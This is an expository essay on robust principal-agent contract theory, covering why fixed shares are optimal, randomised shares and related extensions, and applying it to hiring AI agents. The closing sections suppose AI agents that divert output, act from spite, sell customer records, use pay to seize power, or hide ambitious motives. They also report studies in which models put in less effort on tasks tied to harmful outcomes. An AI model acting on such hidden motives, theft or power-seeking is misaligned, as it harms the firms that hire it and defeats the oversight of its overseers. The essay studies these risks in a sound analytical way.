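Kambhampati and colleagues reach the same line by a shorter route. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for two numbers, λ and μ, that make λU + μ as large as possible while λw(y) + μ stays at or below y − w(y) for every output. At the solution, λU + μ is the contract's guarantee, and λ is how much the principal gains from each extra 1 that the agent is sure of earning. If she raises the pay until the constraint holds exactly at every output, she gets the contract

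$$\hat{w}(y) = \frac{y - \mu}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The same λ and μ still satisfy the constraints, and U has not fallen, so the guarantee is at least as high. For the bonus of 141.4, λ is about 0.414 and μ is zero, so the share is again 1/1.414, or 70.7%.

Lucas Maestri suggested another argument to Carroll. Under the bonus of 141.4, the known work brings in 100 on average and pays the agent 35.4 of it. Suppose the firm instead pays him a flat 35.4% share of income. If he does the known work, both sides get what they got before. Now suppose he finds an unknown action that he prefers under the share and that brings in only 29.3 on average. Then under the bonus he could have found a gamble with the same cost that works out like the known work 29.3% of the time and brings in nothing the rest of the time. It would pay him the same amount and leave the firm with the same amount. The same construction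 works for any average income below 100, so the bonus can't have the better guarantee. Its guarantee is much worse (4.3 against 18.9), because the gamble can also leave out the outcome where income is 100, which pays the agent nothing.

Carroll shows that no other contract can match the guarantee of the best linear contract if every known action other than doing nothing gives each possible output some chance of occurring. The work in the example meets this condition, so the half share is the only contract that guarantees 25.

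### Earlier arguments for sharing

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, considered a landlord who doesn't know how costly it is for a worker to produce. In their main case, producing y costs the worker ay², where a is any positive number. If the worker keeps a share k, he produces k/(2a) and the landlord gets k(1 − k)/(2a). That is largest at k = 1/2 whatever a is, so the landlord can choose the best fixed share, half the crop, without knowing a.

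Once the landlord can use other rules, no rule is best for every a. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore scored each rule by its efficiency ratio, the landlord's gain divided by the most he could have gained had he known a. A landlord who knew a could get 1/(4a), while the equal split gives him 1/(8a), so its ratio is always one half. They proved that every other rule in a very broad class, including rules with kinks and jumps, has a lower ratio in its worst case. If the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on a, however, some other rule does at least as well as the equal split for every a within that limit and better for some.

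*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) uses an ordinary Bayesian model in which the agent can adjust his effort over time. The principal may base pay on the whole history of results, yet the best contract is a linear function of the final total. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed this partly to the agent's many options, which let him exploit complicated pay rules. Carroll instead credits their assumption that the agent's attitude to risk doesn't change with his wealth, which means the best incentives at any moment don't depend on past results. Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected that robustness explained the popularity of linear contracts, but thought the point "cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model".

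Peter Diamond came closer to Carroll's reasoning in *Managerial Incentives* (1998), which dealt with managers who both exert effort and choose among strategies. In the 1995 working paper, Diamond first considers large firms, where a manager's choices can move profits by billions while the pay needed to induce effort is in the millions. Pay that is not proportional to profit distorts those choices, and the best contract approaches a fixed share as the cost of effort becomes small by comparison. Diamond then supposes that the manager can rearrange the odds of different profits in any way that keeps the average the same. In that case, he shows, a fixed share costs the firm no more than any other way of inducing effort.

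Diamond's result allows many contracts to do equally well. Suppose the agent in the example could turn the results of his work into an even chance of 0 or 200. A bonus of 50 for an income of 200 would then pay him 25 on average, just as a quarter share would. The firm would have no reason to prefer the share if it knew this gamble was available, but sharing is better when it doesn't know which gambles he can take.

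Carroll also credits Sylvain Chassang, who in 2013 published the same lower bound on what a share guarantees, using the same calculation. Chassang also proved that linear contracts are best in the worst case for one class of problems. Like Hurwicz and Shapiro, he judged contracts by a ratio, in his case the principal's profit divided by the total surplus available. Carroll's principal instead maximises her worst-case expected profit, and her known actions can be any set that includes at least one worth doing.

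### What the proof needs

Without limited liability, the firm could again charge the agent up front and let him keep all the income. A fee of 75 would guarantee the firm 75 whatever unknown actions he had, three times as much as the half share does. This works only if the agent can bear losing 75 whenever the income is zero. If the minimum payment is some amount m other than zero, the best contract pays m plus a fixed share.

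The proof assumes that the principal and the agent are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so it can treat each action as a single point with an average output and an average pay. Carroll reports that a version of the argument still works if they dislike risk in ways the principal knows. The straight line then relates their utilities instead of their money, so a cautious agent's pay need not be a fixed share of output.

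The principal must also regard a wide enough range of actions as possible. One unknown action is enough, provided it could take almost any form. Suppose the firm knew that every action the agent could take made an income of 100 exactly twice as likely as an income of 200, as the known work does. A bonus of 200 for an income of 200 would then pay him half of the average income, whatever he did, and would guarantee the firm 25, just like the half share. If any action is possible, the same bonus guarantees the firm nothing, because the agent can switch to a gamble that only ever brings in 0 or 200, and the firm has to hand over the whole 200 when the gamble succeeds.

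Some of the possible actions are implausible. The worst action for the half share produces an average of 50 at no cost to the agent, and Carroll expects readers to object that nobody produces large amounts of output for free. He shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, as long as that minimum is a convex function (one that never bends downwards). He also assumes that the principal and the agent agree on how likely each outcome of an action is, even though she doesn't know which actions he has. That seems reasonable for gambles with familiar risks, but less so for an action nobody has tried.

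Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent maximises his pay minus his cost, and so won't accept less than U. An agent who overlooks the known work, or misjudges what it would earn him, may well accept less. An agent who gets something besides pay from an action can also accept lower pay for it, and the firm's payoff falls with his pay. Carroll's result still holds if the principal knows a modest upper limit on such private benefits, but not if the agent might be able to steal all the output.

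## Does the fixed share survive richer contracts and other kinds of ignorance?

The half share is the best single contract for a firm that knows one way the agent can work and treats any other as possible. But the firm could also offer the agent a choice of contracts, draw one at random, or base the agent's pay on more than income. It might also not know other things, such as the odds of each income or what the agent thinks those odds are.

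### Letting the agent choose

A menu of contracts might help because a firm that knew the agent's true actions could earn more than it does with the half share, and the agent's choice from a menu reveals something about those actions. Suppose the firm lets the agent choose between the half share and the bonus of 141.4 paid when income is 200. An agent who can do only the known work takes the half share, which earns him 25 after costs, compared with 10.4 from the bonus, and the firm keeps 50.

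Now suppose he also has a costless gamble that brings in 200 one time in five. If the firm offered only the half share, he would do the known work, because the gamble would earn him only 20 on average. With the menu, he takes the bonus and gambles, which earns him 28.3. The firm gets 11.7 instead of 50.

Carroll proves that no menu of contracts has a higher guarantee than the best single contract. Let w<sub>0</sub> be the contract the agent would choose from the menu if he had only the known actions. If w<sub>0</sub> alone guaranteed less than the menu, there would be some unknown action that he prefers to the known ones under w<sub>0</sub> and that leaves the principal with less than the menu's guarantee. An agent who has that action and is offered the whole menu still takes the action, because no contract on the menu makes the known actions worth more to him than w<sub>0</sub> does. He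 leaves w<sub>0</sub> only for a contract that pays him at least as much for that action, so the principal gets no more than she would under w<sub>0</sub>, which contradicts the menu's guarantee.

### Drawing the share at random

Carroll suspected that a principal could do better by choosing her contract at random but left the problem open. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that she can, by tossing a coin between the best share and a slightly smaller one.

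Suppose the firm tosses a coin and offers the agent 50% of income on heads and 40% on tails, and the agent sees the result before he chooses what to do. The 40% share alone guarantees the firm only 22.5, less than the 25 that the half share guarantees. The coin toss nevertheless guarantees 27.5, because the two shares have different worst cases. The worst case for the half share is a costless action that brings in an average of 50, and for the 40% share it is a costless action that brings in an average of 37.5. An agent who has both actions never takes the second, since both are costless and the second pays him less. If he has only the second, he goes back to the known work whenever the coin lands on heads.

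| Agent's unknown option | Half share | Coin toss, 50% or 40% | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 55 | 38.2 |
| Costless, average income 37.5 | 50 | 36.3 | 38.2 |
| Costless, average income 50 | 25 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
| Guarantee | 25 | 27.5 | 38.2 |

The last column comes from *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, where Peng and Tang (2024) found the best lottery over all contracts. They later merged their work with another team's in the paper by Kambhampati and colleagues. The agent is still offered only a fixed share of output, because any lottery over contracts does at least as well if each contract is replaced by a suitable share with the same probability.

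To see why a lottery works, let e(α) be the average output of whatever action the agent takes when his share is α. A small increase in his share, dα, is worth e(α)dα to him. Adding up these gains from a share of zero to a share of s gives his payoff at s, which is at least sE − c because he can always do the known work. The principal gets (1 − α)e(α) when she draws α. If she draws α between 0 and s with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α), the two factors cancel and her average payoff is

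$$\frac{1}{-\ln(1-s)}\int_0^s e(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{sE-c}{-\ln(1-s)}.$$

She then picks the s that maximizes the right-hand side. With E = 100 and c = 25, the best s is about 0.618 and the guarantee is 36.8/0.961, or about 38.2. That is just over 50% more than the half share guarantees. The firm draws shares between zero and 61.8%, with an average of about 36%. The agent gets more than half in about 28% of draws.

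No lottery can do better, because the agent might have a range of options against which no contract of any shape earns the firm more than 38.2 on average. With these options, he can bring in an average of 38.2 at no cost, 60 at a cost of about 4.5, 100 at a cost of 25, and any average in between at an intermediate cost. For the same reason, the firm cannot improve on the lottery by drawing menus at random.

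The relative gain grows as the known work gets more expensive. If the work cost 4, the guarantee would rise from 64 to 73, and if it cost 64, from 4 to 11.3. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio between the two guarantees has no upper limit. The lottery can help even when the best single contract pays nothing. In their example, the agent has one action that costs nothing and produces 1.25 on average, and another that costs 1 and produces 4 on average. A firm that pays nothing is guaranteed 1.25, but the best lottery guarantees 1.53 and also leaves the agent better off.

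### When a lottery hedges

In Peng and Tang's model, the principal announces the odds, an imaginary adversary who knows those odds chooses what the agent can do, and then the principal draws a share. If the adversary chose after the draw, he would give the agent the worst option for that share. The coin toss would then guarantee the average of 25 and 22.5, and the firm would do better to offer the half share every time.

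Often the agent already exists when the firm draws the share at random, so the draw cannot change what the agent is able to do. But the draw might affect the agent's abilities if a hostile vendor could see the share first and then build an agent to exploit it.

Kambhampati notes that whether a lottery helps also depends on when the principal believes the uncertainty is resolved. About 30% of the time, the best lottery draws a share below 25%, which does not cover the cost of the known work and so guarantees nothing by itself. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the firm does not need to commit to honoring such a draw, because every share in the lottery earns it the same 38.2 against the worst-case agent. But a firm that re-evaluates the drawn share by the worst case for that share alone will want to discard it and offer half.

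Without limited liability, no lottery can beat charging the agent 75 up front. Risk aversion is less of a problem, since Kambhampati shows that randomising still helps if the agent is risk-averse and the principal knows its risk preferences.

### Paying for more than output

The client of a marketing agent may see complaints and refunds as well as income. Carroll extends his theorem to a principal who sees several measures, z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>k</sub>, one of which is output. She also knows a minimum cost for any combination of their averages, which must be a convex function. Some contract of the form

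$$w(z) = \alpha_1 z_1 + \cdots + \alpha_k z_k + \beta$$

then has the best guarantee. The contract sets a fixed rate for each measure and sometimes adds a lump sum.

An extra measure helps only if it is informative about cost. Suppose the client knows that earning a given income costs the agent much more if he avoids annoying customers. She can then use the number of complaints to tell which way he earned it, and deducting a fixed amount for each complaint may be worthwhile. But if the agent might be able to produce any number of complaints, including none, at no cost, rewarding a low number would just give him another way to get paid without producing output.

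The same theorem can produce a contract in which pay is not a straight line in output. In Carroll's example, the principal sees only output, y, but she knows that steady output costs the agent more to produce than risky output with the same average. Since the variance of output depends on the average of y², she can treat y² as a second measure. The best contract then pays one rate for y and another for y².

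### When only the averages are known

Suppose the firm is now sure that the agent can only do the known work or nothing. It knows that the work costs the agent 25 and brings in an average of 100, but not the odds of each income. The bonus of 100 for an income of 200 guarantees the firm nothing, because the work might bring in exactly 100 every time, and then the agent would never earn the bonus. A 25% share pays him an average of 25 whatever the odds, so he works and the firm keeps an average of 75.

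Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, proved that for any list of actions, a fixed share has the best guarantee if the principal knows each action's cost and average output but nothing else about the odds. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short argument for when output can be anything between zero and some maximum. Every action might yield only zero or the maximum, in whatever proportions give the right average. Only two of the contract's payments then matter, so the agent behaves as if paid along the straight line that joins them. The line earns the principal the same amount under any other odds with the same averages, because its average pay depends only on average output. The original contract therefore can't have a better guarantee than the line, and the principal can drop any lump sum, which leaves a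 fixed share.

The firm offers the agent a 25% share here, compared with 50% in Carroll's model, and its guarantee is 75 instead of 25. The contract has the same form in both cases, but the firm in Carroll's model offers a larger share to protect itself against actions that this firm has ruled out.

Zuo extends the result to agents who divide their effort among several tasks, each with its own signal, and to agents who work for several principals at once. For teams, Zuo assumes that the agents themselves are unsure of the odds and want protection against that uncertainty. If any member's pay is not linear in the signals, the only outcome that is stable under every possible set of odds is that nobody makes any effort.

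Dumav and Khan (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, also assume that neither side knows the odds, though the agent may know more than the firm, and that both judge a contract by its worst case. Suppose the work might bring in 100 for certain or might be an even chance of 0 or 200. Under the bonus of 100, the agent's worst case is the certain 100, which pays him nothing, while the firm's is the gamble, where it pays out 50 on average. Under a share, the worst case for both is a low average. Dumav and Khan show that a contract that gives both sides the same worst case in this way does at least as well as any other.

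### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

The agent may also have his own view of the odds, which the principal may not know. In Rosenthal's *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (2025), the principal judges her payoff by her own beliefs, so the agent's beliefs matter only because they affect what he does.

In Rosenthal's first example, output lies between 0 and 160. Low effort costs the agent nothing and produces 40 on average, medium effort costs 8 and produces 80, and high effort costs 20 and produces 120. Both sides agree on these averages. The principal thinks output will equal the average exactly, while the agent may believe any odds that give the same average. Under a 30% share, whatever odds he believes, he expects to earn 16 after costs from either medium or high effort and 12 from low effort. He chooses high effort, and the principal keeps 84. A contract that doesn't ensure high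 effort can guarantee her at most 80, and Rosenthal shows that the 30% share is the only best contract.

If medium effort costs 5 instead of 8, the share must rise to 37.5% for the agent to choose high effort, and the principal keeps only 75. She does better by paying him all output above 80 and nothing below it. By her own reckoning, she then keeps 80 whether he chooses medium or high effort, so she only has to rule out low effort. The most optimistic agent believes that low effort produces 160 a quarter of the time, which would earn him 20. High effort earns him at least 40, or 20 after costs, so no agent strictly prefers low effort and the principal is guaranteed 80.

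This contract is what Rosenthal calls a linear bonus contract, which pays a share of output above a threshold. Rosenthal proves that such contracts are best in general when everyone agrees on the averages. The 100% share in this example is a coincidence.

The threshold stops working if output can be much higher. If output can reach 250 and everything else is the same, an agent might believe that low effort has a 16% chance of bringing in 250 and otherwise brings in nothing. He then expects low effort to pay him 27.2, which is more than the 20 he might expect from high effort. The principal has to go back to the 37.5% share and its guarantee of 75. Rosenthal shows that neither menus nor lotteries can raise this guarantee, although a lottery helps in Carroll's model. Shares also remain best in some cases where the agent's beliefs about average output are unknown, if his beliefs about how output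 rises with effort are suitably regular.

A fixed share serves a different purpose in Rosenthal's model than in Carroll's. Carroll's agent chooses among gambles, and a share makes him care about average output, as the principal does. In Rosenthal's model, the agent chooses only how hard to work, and the principal wants him to work hard without overpaying him. A share gives her certainty about how he will respond.

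### When the agent can try again

So far, the agent has made one choice and had to accept the result. An agent who writes marketing campaigns could instead draft several, test each in a trial, and submit the best. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) extends Carroll's model to allow this kind of search. The agent has a set of projects, pays a fixed cost to try each one, and stops when he likes. He then submits one result, and the principal pays him based on it. She knows only one of his projects.

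Let the firm's known work be that project, so trying it costs 25 and brings in 0, 100 or 200. The best contract is now debt. The firm keeps everything up to a threshold r, and the agent keeps the rest. The threshold solves

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(y-r,\,0)] = c,$$

which makes the agent just willing to try the known project. For our firm, (200 − r)/4 = 25 gives r = 100. This is the bonus of 100 for an income of 200 again, and here it guarantees 75, which is everything the known project creates.

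The one-in-a-thousand long shot that ruined this bonus in Carroll's model does no harm here. The agent takes it first, almost always gets nothing, and then turns to the known project, which he is just willing to try. When the long shot succeeds, the firm keeps 100.

The firm now risks the agent settling too early. If he has a costless project that is certain to bring in 1, a 25% share of it pays him 0.25. He could lose that by going on, and the known project isn't worth the trouble, so he stops and the firm gets 0.75. A 50% share guarantees the firm more, but a safe, costless income of 66.7 is enough to make him stop, which leaves the firm with 33.3. No other share guarantees more for this project. Debt removes the temptation to stop early because the agent earns nothing from a result below 100.

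Durandard and colleagues describe all the contracts that achieve the full guarantee. These contracts pay nothing on income up to the known project's surplus (75 in the example) and never pay more than the income above that level. If the agent has only the known project, his average pay exactly equals his cost. One such contract pays 62.5% of income above 80. Menus, lotteries and payments for several results can't improve on the guarantee, because the principal already gets all the surplus she can be sure exists. If she knows several projects, she usually can't secure all the surplus, but the best contract still needs a threshold.

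### When the agent only roughly maximises

All these models assume that the agent picks his best action. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lets him take any action that is less than δ worse for him than his best, and assumes he takes whichever of these is worst for the principal. He might misread the contract or lack the computing power to find his best action, or the principal might be slightly wrong about his costs. The principal knows every action he could take and the odds of each outcome under it.

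Suppose the agent can only do the known work or nothing, and δ is 1. The bonus of 100 leaves him with nothing after costs, so idling is as good for him as working and the firm may get nothing. A bonus of 104 makes working better for him by 1, so he works and the firm keeps 74. The firm can't do better, because any contract that earns it a profit must leave the agent with at least δ.

With more actions, the loss can be larger. Bacchiocchi and colleagues protect any contract by moving each payment part of the way towards the principal's reward, which gives the agent a slice of her profit. Scale the money so that the largest reward is 1, and make the slice √δ. Under the original contract, the agent had no reason to prefer any other action to the intended one. He will now accept another action only if his slice falls by less than δ, so the principal's original profit from it can be lower by at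 most δ/√δ = √δ. She also gives up the slice itself. Her guarantee is therefore at least

$$\mathrm{OPT} - 2\sqrt{\delta} + \delta,$$

where OPT is what she could earn from an agent who maximised exactly. If δ is 0.01, she gives away a tenth of her profit and loses at most 0.19 in all.

A fixed share is not generally the best contract here. When δ is tiny, the problem is almost the standard one with known actions, where the best contract can have an odd shape. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best contract in polynomial time. Under a fixed share, though, the firm loses little when the agent maximises only roughly. With δ = 1, an agent on the half share may accept 24 instead of 25, so the firm's guarantee in Carroll's model drops only from 25 to 24.

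The table shows what three contracts guarantee the same firm, depending on what the firm doesn't know. In each row, the firm is right about everything else.

| What the firm does not know | All income above 100 | 25% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else the agent can do, if he chooses once | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| The odds of each income, given the average | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| What other projects he has, if he can try them in turn | 75 | 0 | 33.3 |
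| Which of his actions within 1 of the best he will take | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each of the three contracts is the best single contract in one of the first three rows, but only the half share guarantees something in every row. The other two guarantee nothing in most rows. A firm that doesn't know which kind of ignorance it faces therefore has a reason to choose the half share, though no theorem here covers all four kinds at once.

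### What a fixed share needs

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, ask what the models that favour fixed shares have in common. They replace the agent with any counterparty, such as a person, a team or a company. For each contract, they consider only the set of output distributions that the principal thinks might result. They state two conditions on these sets.

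Under the Richness condition, if a distribution might result from a contract, so might any other distribution that has the same average output and pays the counterparty at least as much. Under Responsiveness, a distribution that could not result from the old contract still can't result from a new one if the new contract pays no more for it on average, and pays at least as much on average for every distribution that might have resulted before. Roughly, the counterparty doesn't move towards something that has become less rewarding.

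If both conditions hold, some linear contract does at least as well as any other contract. Any contract pays the agent some share of average output under the worst distribution that might result from it. Suppose a linear contract always pays that share. It then pays more than the original contract for the higher-output distributions that might have resulted, and less for any with lower average output. By Responsiveness, the linear contract can't lead to lower average output than that worst distribution. The principal keeps a fixed share of output, so its profit can't be lower either.

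Richness fails in the search model. When the agent has only the known project, the bonus of 100 pays him 25 on average. An even chance of 0 or 200 has the same average output and would pay him 50, so Richness would require this to be a possible result. It is impossible because an agent who draws 0 will go on to try the known project.

Responsiveness can fail when the principal hires a supervisor who in turn hires the agent, as in Walton and Carroll's model. A fixed share is still best for the principal if the supervisor knows exactly what the agent can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but is unsure of the rest and so plans for the worst. If the supervisor knows only what the principal knows, Responsiveness fails, and a contract of another shape can do better than any fixed share.

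Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. If a slightly stronger form of Richness holds but Responsiveness fails between two contracts that are not obviously wasteful, then for some way of valuing the results, the principal does better with a non-linear contract than with any linear one. So the case for a fixed share can depend on what an intermediary knows, even when the principal's own knowledge of the agent stays the same. The case can fail, for example, when a client buys campaigns from a vendor that runs another company's AI model and understands the model's abilities no better than she does.

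## What is left of the guarantee if the agent wants something besides its pay?

So far, the principal may have known little about what the agent can do, but she has known that he wants more pay and less work. Carroll's guarantee depends on this. If the agent chooses something else over the known work, the principal can conclude that the alternative pays him well, and when his pay is a share of output, anything that pays him well also pays her. But an agent who enjoys the alternative for its own sake may choose it even if it pays him almost nothing.

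Carroll allows for such an agent by treating a private benefit as a negative cost, so a fixed share remains best when the principal knows a modest limit on such benefits. But he warns that the model does not suit situations where "the private benefits from undesirable actions could potentially be very large".

### A limit on private benefits

Carroll does not work out the guarantee for this case, but it takes only a few lines. The firm's known work again brings in an average of E = 100 and costs the agent c = 25. Let B be the largest private benefit that any action could give him. Under a share of α, the known work is worth αE − c to him. If he does something else, his pay and his private benefit must add up to at least that much, so his pay alone is at least αE − c − B. The firm keeps (1 − α)/α for every 1 it pays him, so it is guaranteed

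$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha E - c - B).$$

This is the old guarantee with c + B in place of c. The best share and the best guarantee are therefore

$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{\frac{c+B}{E}}, \qquad V^* = \left(\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c+B}\right)^2.$$

| Largest private benefit, B | Best share | Guarantee | Guarantee if the firm keeps to the half share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 16 | 14 |
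| 24 | 0.7 | 9 | 1 |
| 56 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When B is 11, for example, the firm offers 60%, and the known work earns the agent 35 after costs. The worst alternative brings in an average of 40 and gives the agent a private benefit of 11. The agent's pay is 24, so its total is again 35, and the firm keeps 16.

The guarantee disappears when the private benefit B reaches 75 because that is all the value the known work creates. Even an agent who kept all the income would earn only 75 by working, so the firm cannot pay enough to outweigh B without losing money.

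The less the firm trusts the agent, the larger the share it must give him, because his pay is the only thing that competes with his other interests. This protection is expensive if the agent turns out to have no other interests and can only do the known work. The firm then keeps 50 under the half share and 10 under the 90% share.

The firm doesn't need to know B exactly. If it offers 60% because it expects B to be 11, it is still guaranteed about 7.3 when B is actually 24, and the guarantee reaches zero only when B is 35. Drawing the share at random also helps, since the argument for the lottery still holds when the cost is c + B. With B at 24, the best lottery guarantees about 19.3, compared with 9 for the best fixed share. Both guarantee nothing once B reaches 75.

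### An unknown weight on money

The agent might also care about money less than the firm supposes. Suppose he values each 1 of pay at k, where the firm knows only that k is at least m. He maximises k times his pay, minus his costs. Dividing everything by k doesn't change which action he prefers, so he behaves like Carroll's agent with costs of c/k. The worst case is k = m, and the guarantee becomes

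$$\left(\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c/m}\right)^2,$$

with a best share of √(c/(mE)). No contract can guarantee more, because an agent with a weight of exactly m is an agent from Carroll's model with higher costs. The share that is best against him does at least as well against agents who value money more.

If m is 1/2, the agent acts as if the work cost him 50. The firm should offer 71%, which guarantees the firm about 8.6. If m is 1/4, he acts as if the work cost him 100, which is all the work brings in, so the guarantee is zero.

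The two problems make each other worse, because together they replace c with (c + B)/m. Either a private benefit of up to B = 25 or a weight on money as low as m = 1/2 would, on its own, leave the firm with a guarantee of 8.6, but if the firm must allow for both, its guarantee is zero.

### Unknown objectives and unknown actions

An unknown objective is different from an unknown action, even though a private benefit can be written as a negative cost. When the agent gains a new action, the firm can still work out what the known work is worth to him, and having more options can't make him worse off, so the guarantee holds for any number of new actions of any kind. An unknown objective changes what every action is worth to him, including the known work. The figure of 25 depends on what the agent minds doing as well as on the job. If he objects to persuading people to buy things, he might need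 90 to do the marketing work, and the guarantee would fall from 25 to about 0.3.

Not knowing the agent's objective costs the firm less in this example than not knowing his actions. Suppose the firm is sure that he can only do the known work or nothing, but he may value doing nothing at up to 11. A 36% share pays him 11 more than the work costs him, which is enough to make him work, and leaves the firm 64. That is 11 less than it would keep if it knew his objective. Not knowing his actions cost it 50 in Carroll's model, and knowing neither costs it 59.

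An agent with private benefits of up to B makes the same choices as the agent Bacchiocchi and colleagues study, who only roughly maximises his pay after costs, with B in place of their δ. A contract that earns the firm a profit must leave this agent at least B, so the firm can never keep more than 75 − B. It keeps that much when it knows the agent's actions, but once B reaches 75, knowing them doesn't help.

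Bergemann and colleagues also separate the two kinds of ignorance, calling an AI's preferences its alignment and its feasible actions and information its capability. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues instead put robustness to technology and robustness to preferences under one heading when they sort the literature. They prove that an optimal contract exists when the agent's preferences are private and the principal is unsure how they are distributed. Their proof requires the set of types to be compact, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its end points, so it doesn't cover a private benefit with no upper limit. They also accept that they cannot work out what the best contract looks like at this level of generality.

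### Three agents

The formulas cover agents who are distracted from the work or care little for money. An agent could also have goals for the output or the firm.

An agent may want the output for its own ends, as a marketing agent might want a large audience. Suppose it values each 1 of income at 0.5, even when the firm receives it. It will do the known work without pay, because the income is worth 50 to it and its cost is 25. The best share for the firm to pay is then only 11%, and the firm's guarantee is 52.5, more than twice the usual figure. But another agent may want to keep the output. Diverting all the income to itself is worth 100 − 25 = 75, which puts the firm in the last row of the table, with no guarantee. Both agents would accept the job for very little pay, so the firm can't tell them apart by the pay they accept.

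An agent that is indifferent to pay puts zero weight on money, so no contract changes what it does and the firm should pay it nothing. If the agent follows instructions anyway, it still does the work and the firm keeps the whole 100. But the firm can count on that only if it knows something about the agent's other motives, which it can't learn from the contract.

The third agent gains from the firm's losses. Suppose it values each 1 the firm loses as much as 1 of its own pay. Under a 75% share, each 1 of income gives the agent 0.75 and the firm 0.25, which the agent counts as a net gain of 0.5. It therefore acts as an ordinary agent would under the half share and brings in an average of at least 50, so the firm is guaranteed 12.5. If the agent were twice as spiteful, a share of 83% would still guarantee the firm about 8.3. In this model, a large enough share can overcome any fixed degree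 of spite, because the worst the agent can do to the firm is bring in no income.

A real agent might do harm that doesn't show up in the income. If it could sell the firm's customer records, it would gain 300 and the firm would lose 300, four times what the known work creates. The firm would lose money overall, and its safest choice would be not to hire the agent. Pay can also finance further harm. The LessWrong post *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that the payments most likely to help an AI seize power are those that it can spend freely and that bring it lasting influence.

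### Does an AI value its pay?

To use these formulas for an AI, a designer needs reason to believe m is above some level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that an AI agent can usefully be modelled as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work, mainly the cost of computing. They acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. Those companies want money, and the agents may come to weigh payment against cost in the same way, through training or by design.

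As preliminary evidence, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the decline to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort was set to a middle level. Both changes reduced computing, which is consistent with a provider that watches its costs. They are little evidence of whether the model wants money, since Anthropic had chosen its level of effort. A contract may therefore have a solid lower bound on m for the provider but none for the model that does the work.

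Experiments that offer pay directly to the model have mostly found no response. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Verbal offers of money had no detectable effect on accuracy. But the models had limited room to respond, because they averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks without any incentive and the team capped the length of their answers and reasoning.

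Money may be the wrong incentive for the agent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used Mazeika and colleagues' method to measure the preferences of seven models. The fitted rankings predicted about 94% of the choices that had not been used to fit them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the work won. The prompts came in pairs, one offering an outcome the model ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low.

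The models claimed to want the high-ranked outcome, but judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the work done for it 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead stressed that good performance was essential, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better.

The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman also measured how well the models did an assigned task, whereas Carroll's agent chooses among actions. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) comes closer to such a choice by setting coin rewards against models' preferences about what they read. But a model that takes the option with more coins may be responding to a number without wanting the coins. The researchers think this explanation is less likely because different models responded differently.

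Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an offer in a prompt might fail because a reward is an incentive only if the principal can set it, it depends on verified results, and it enters the agent's decision. A budget that the agent cannot spend fails the last condition. In 240 runs with two models, incentive wording had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent resources, such as a stronger model or more computing for a task, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But extra computing makes an agent more capable whatever it wants, so the improvement doesn't show that the agent worked for the reward.

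A designer who wants to assume a lower bound on m would do better to find a form of payment that the particular AI responds to, which might even cost her nothing, and to test it with real payments. Without such a test, the available evidence gives her little reason to set m above zero.

### What could limit its private benefits?

There is more evidence that models care about things besides the task. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models to send money to a named recipient and made every attempt fail. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. Judges preferred this work only 40.5% of the time over work with no such outcome attached. A principal may welcome such scruples,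 but in both experiments effort depended on something no contract mentions. Neither experiment measured how much pay would offset the effect, and B requires that amount.

One way to measure an AI's preferences is to let it choose between real offers. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes looking for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the inexpensive outcome it wants most. The developer would repeat this search over many kinds of task and make the payment whenever the AI appears to cooperate. An AI that already has nearly all the inexpensive things it could want has little to gain from misbehaving to get them.

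When the author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose between the options in one attempt and refused in the other. Even a cooperative AI would reveal only the preferences that are easy to satisfy this way. Redwood Research warns that the procedure does not protect against more ambitious motives that the AI hides, and lists wanting to cause direct harm among the preferences that are hard to satisfy. Those motives would make B large.

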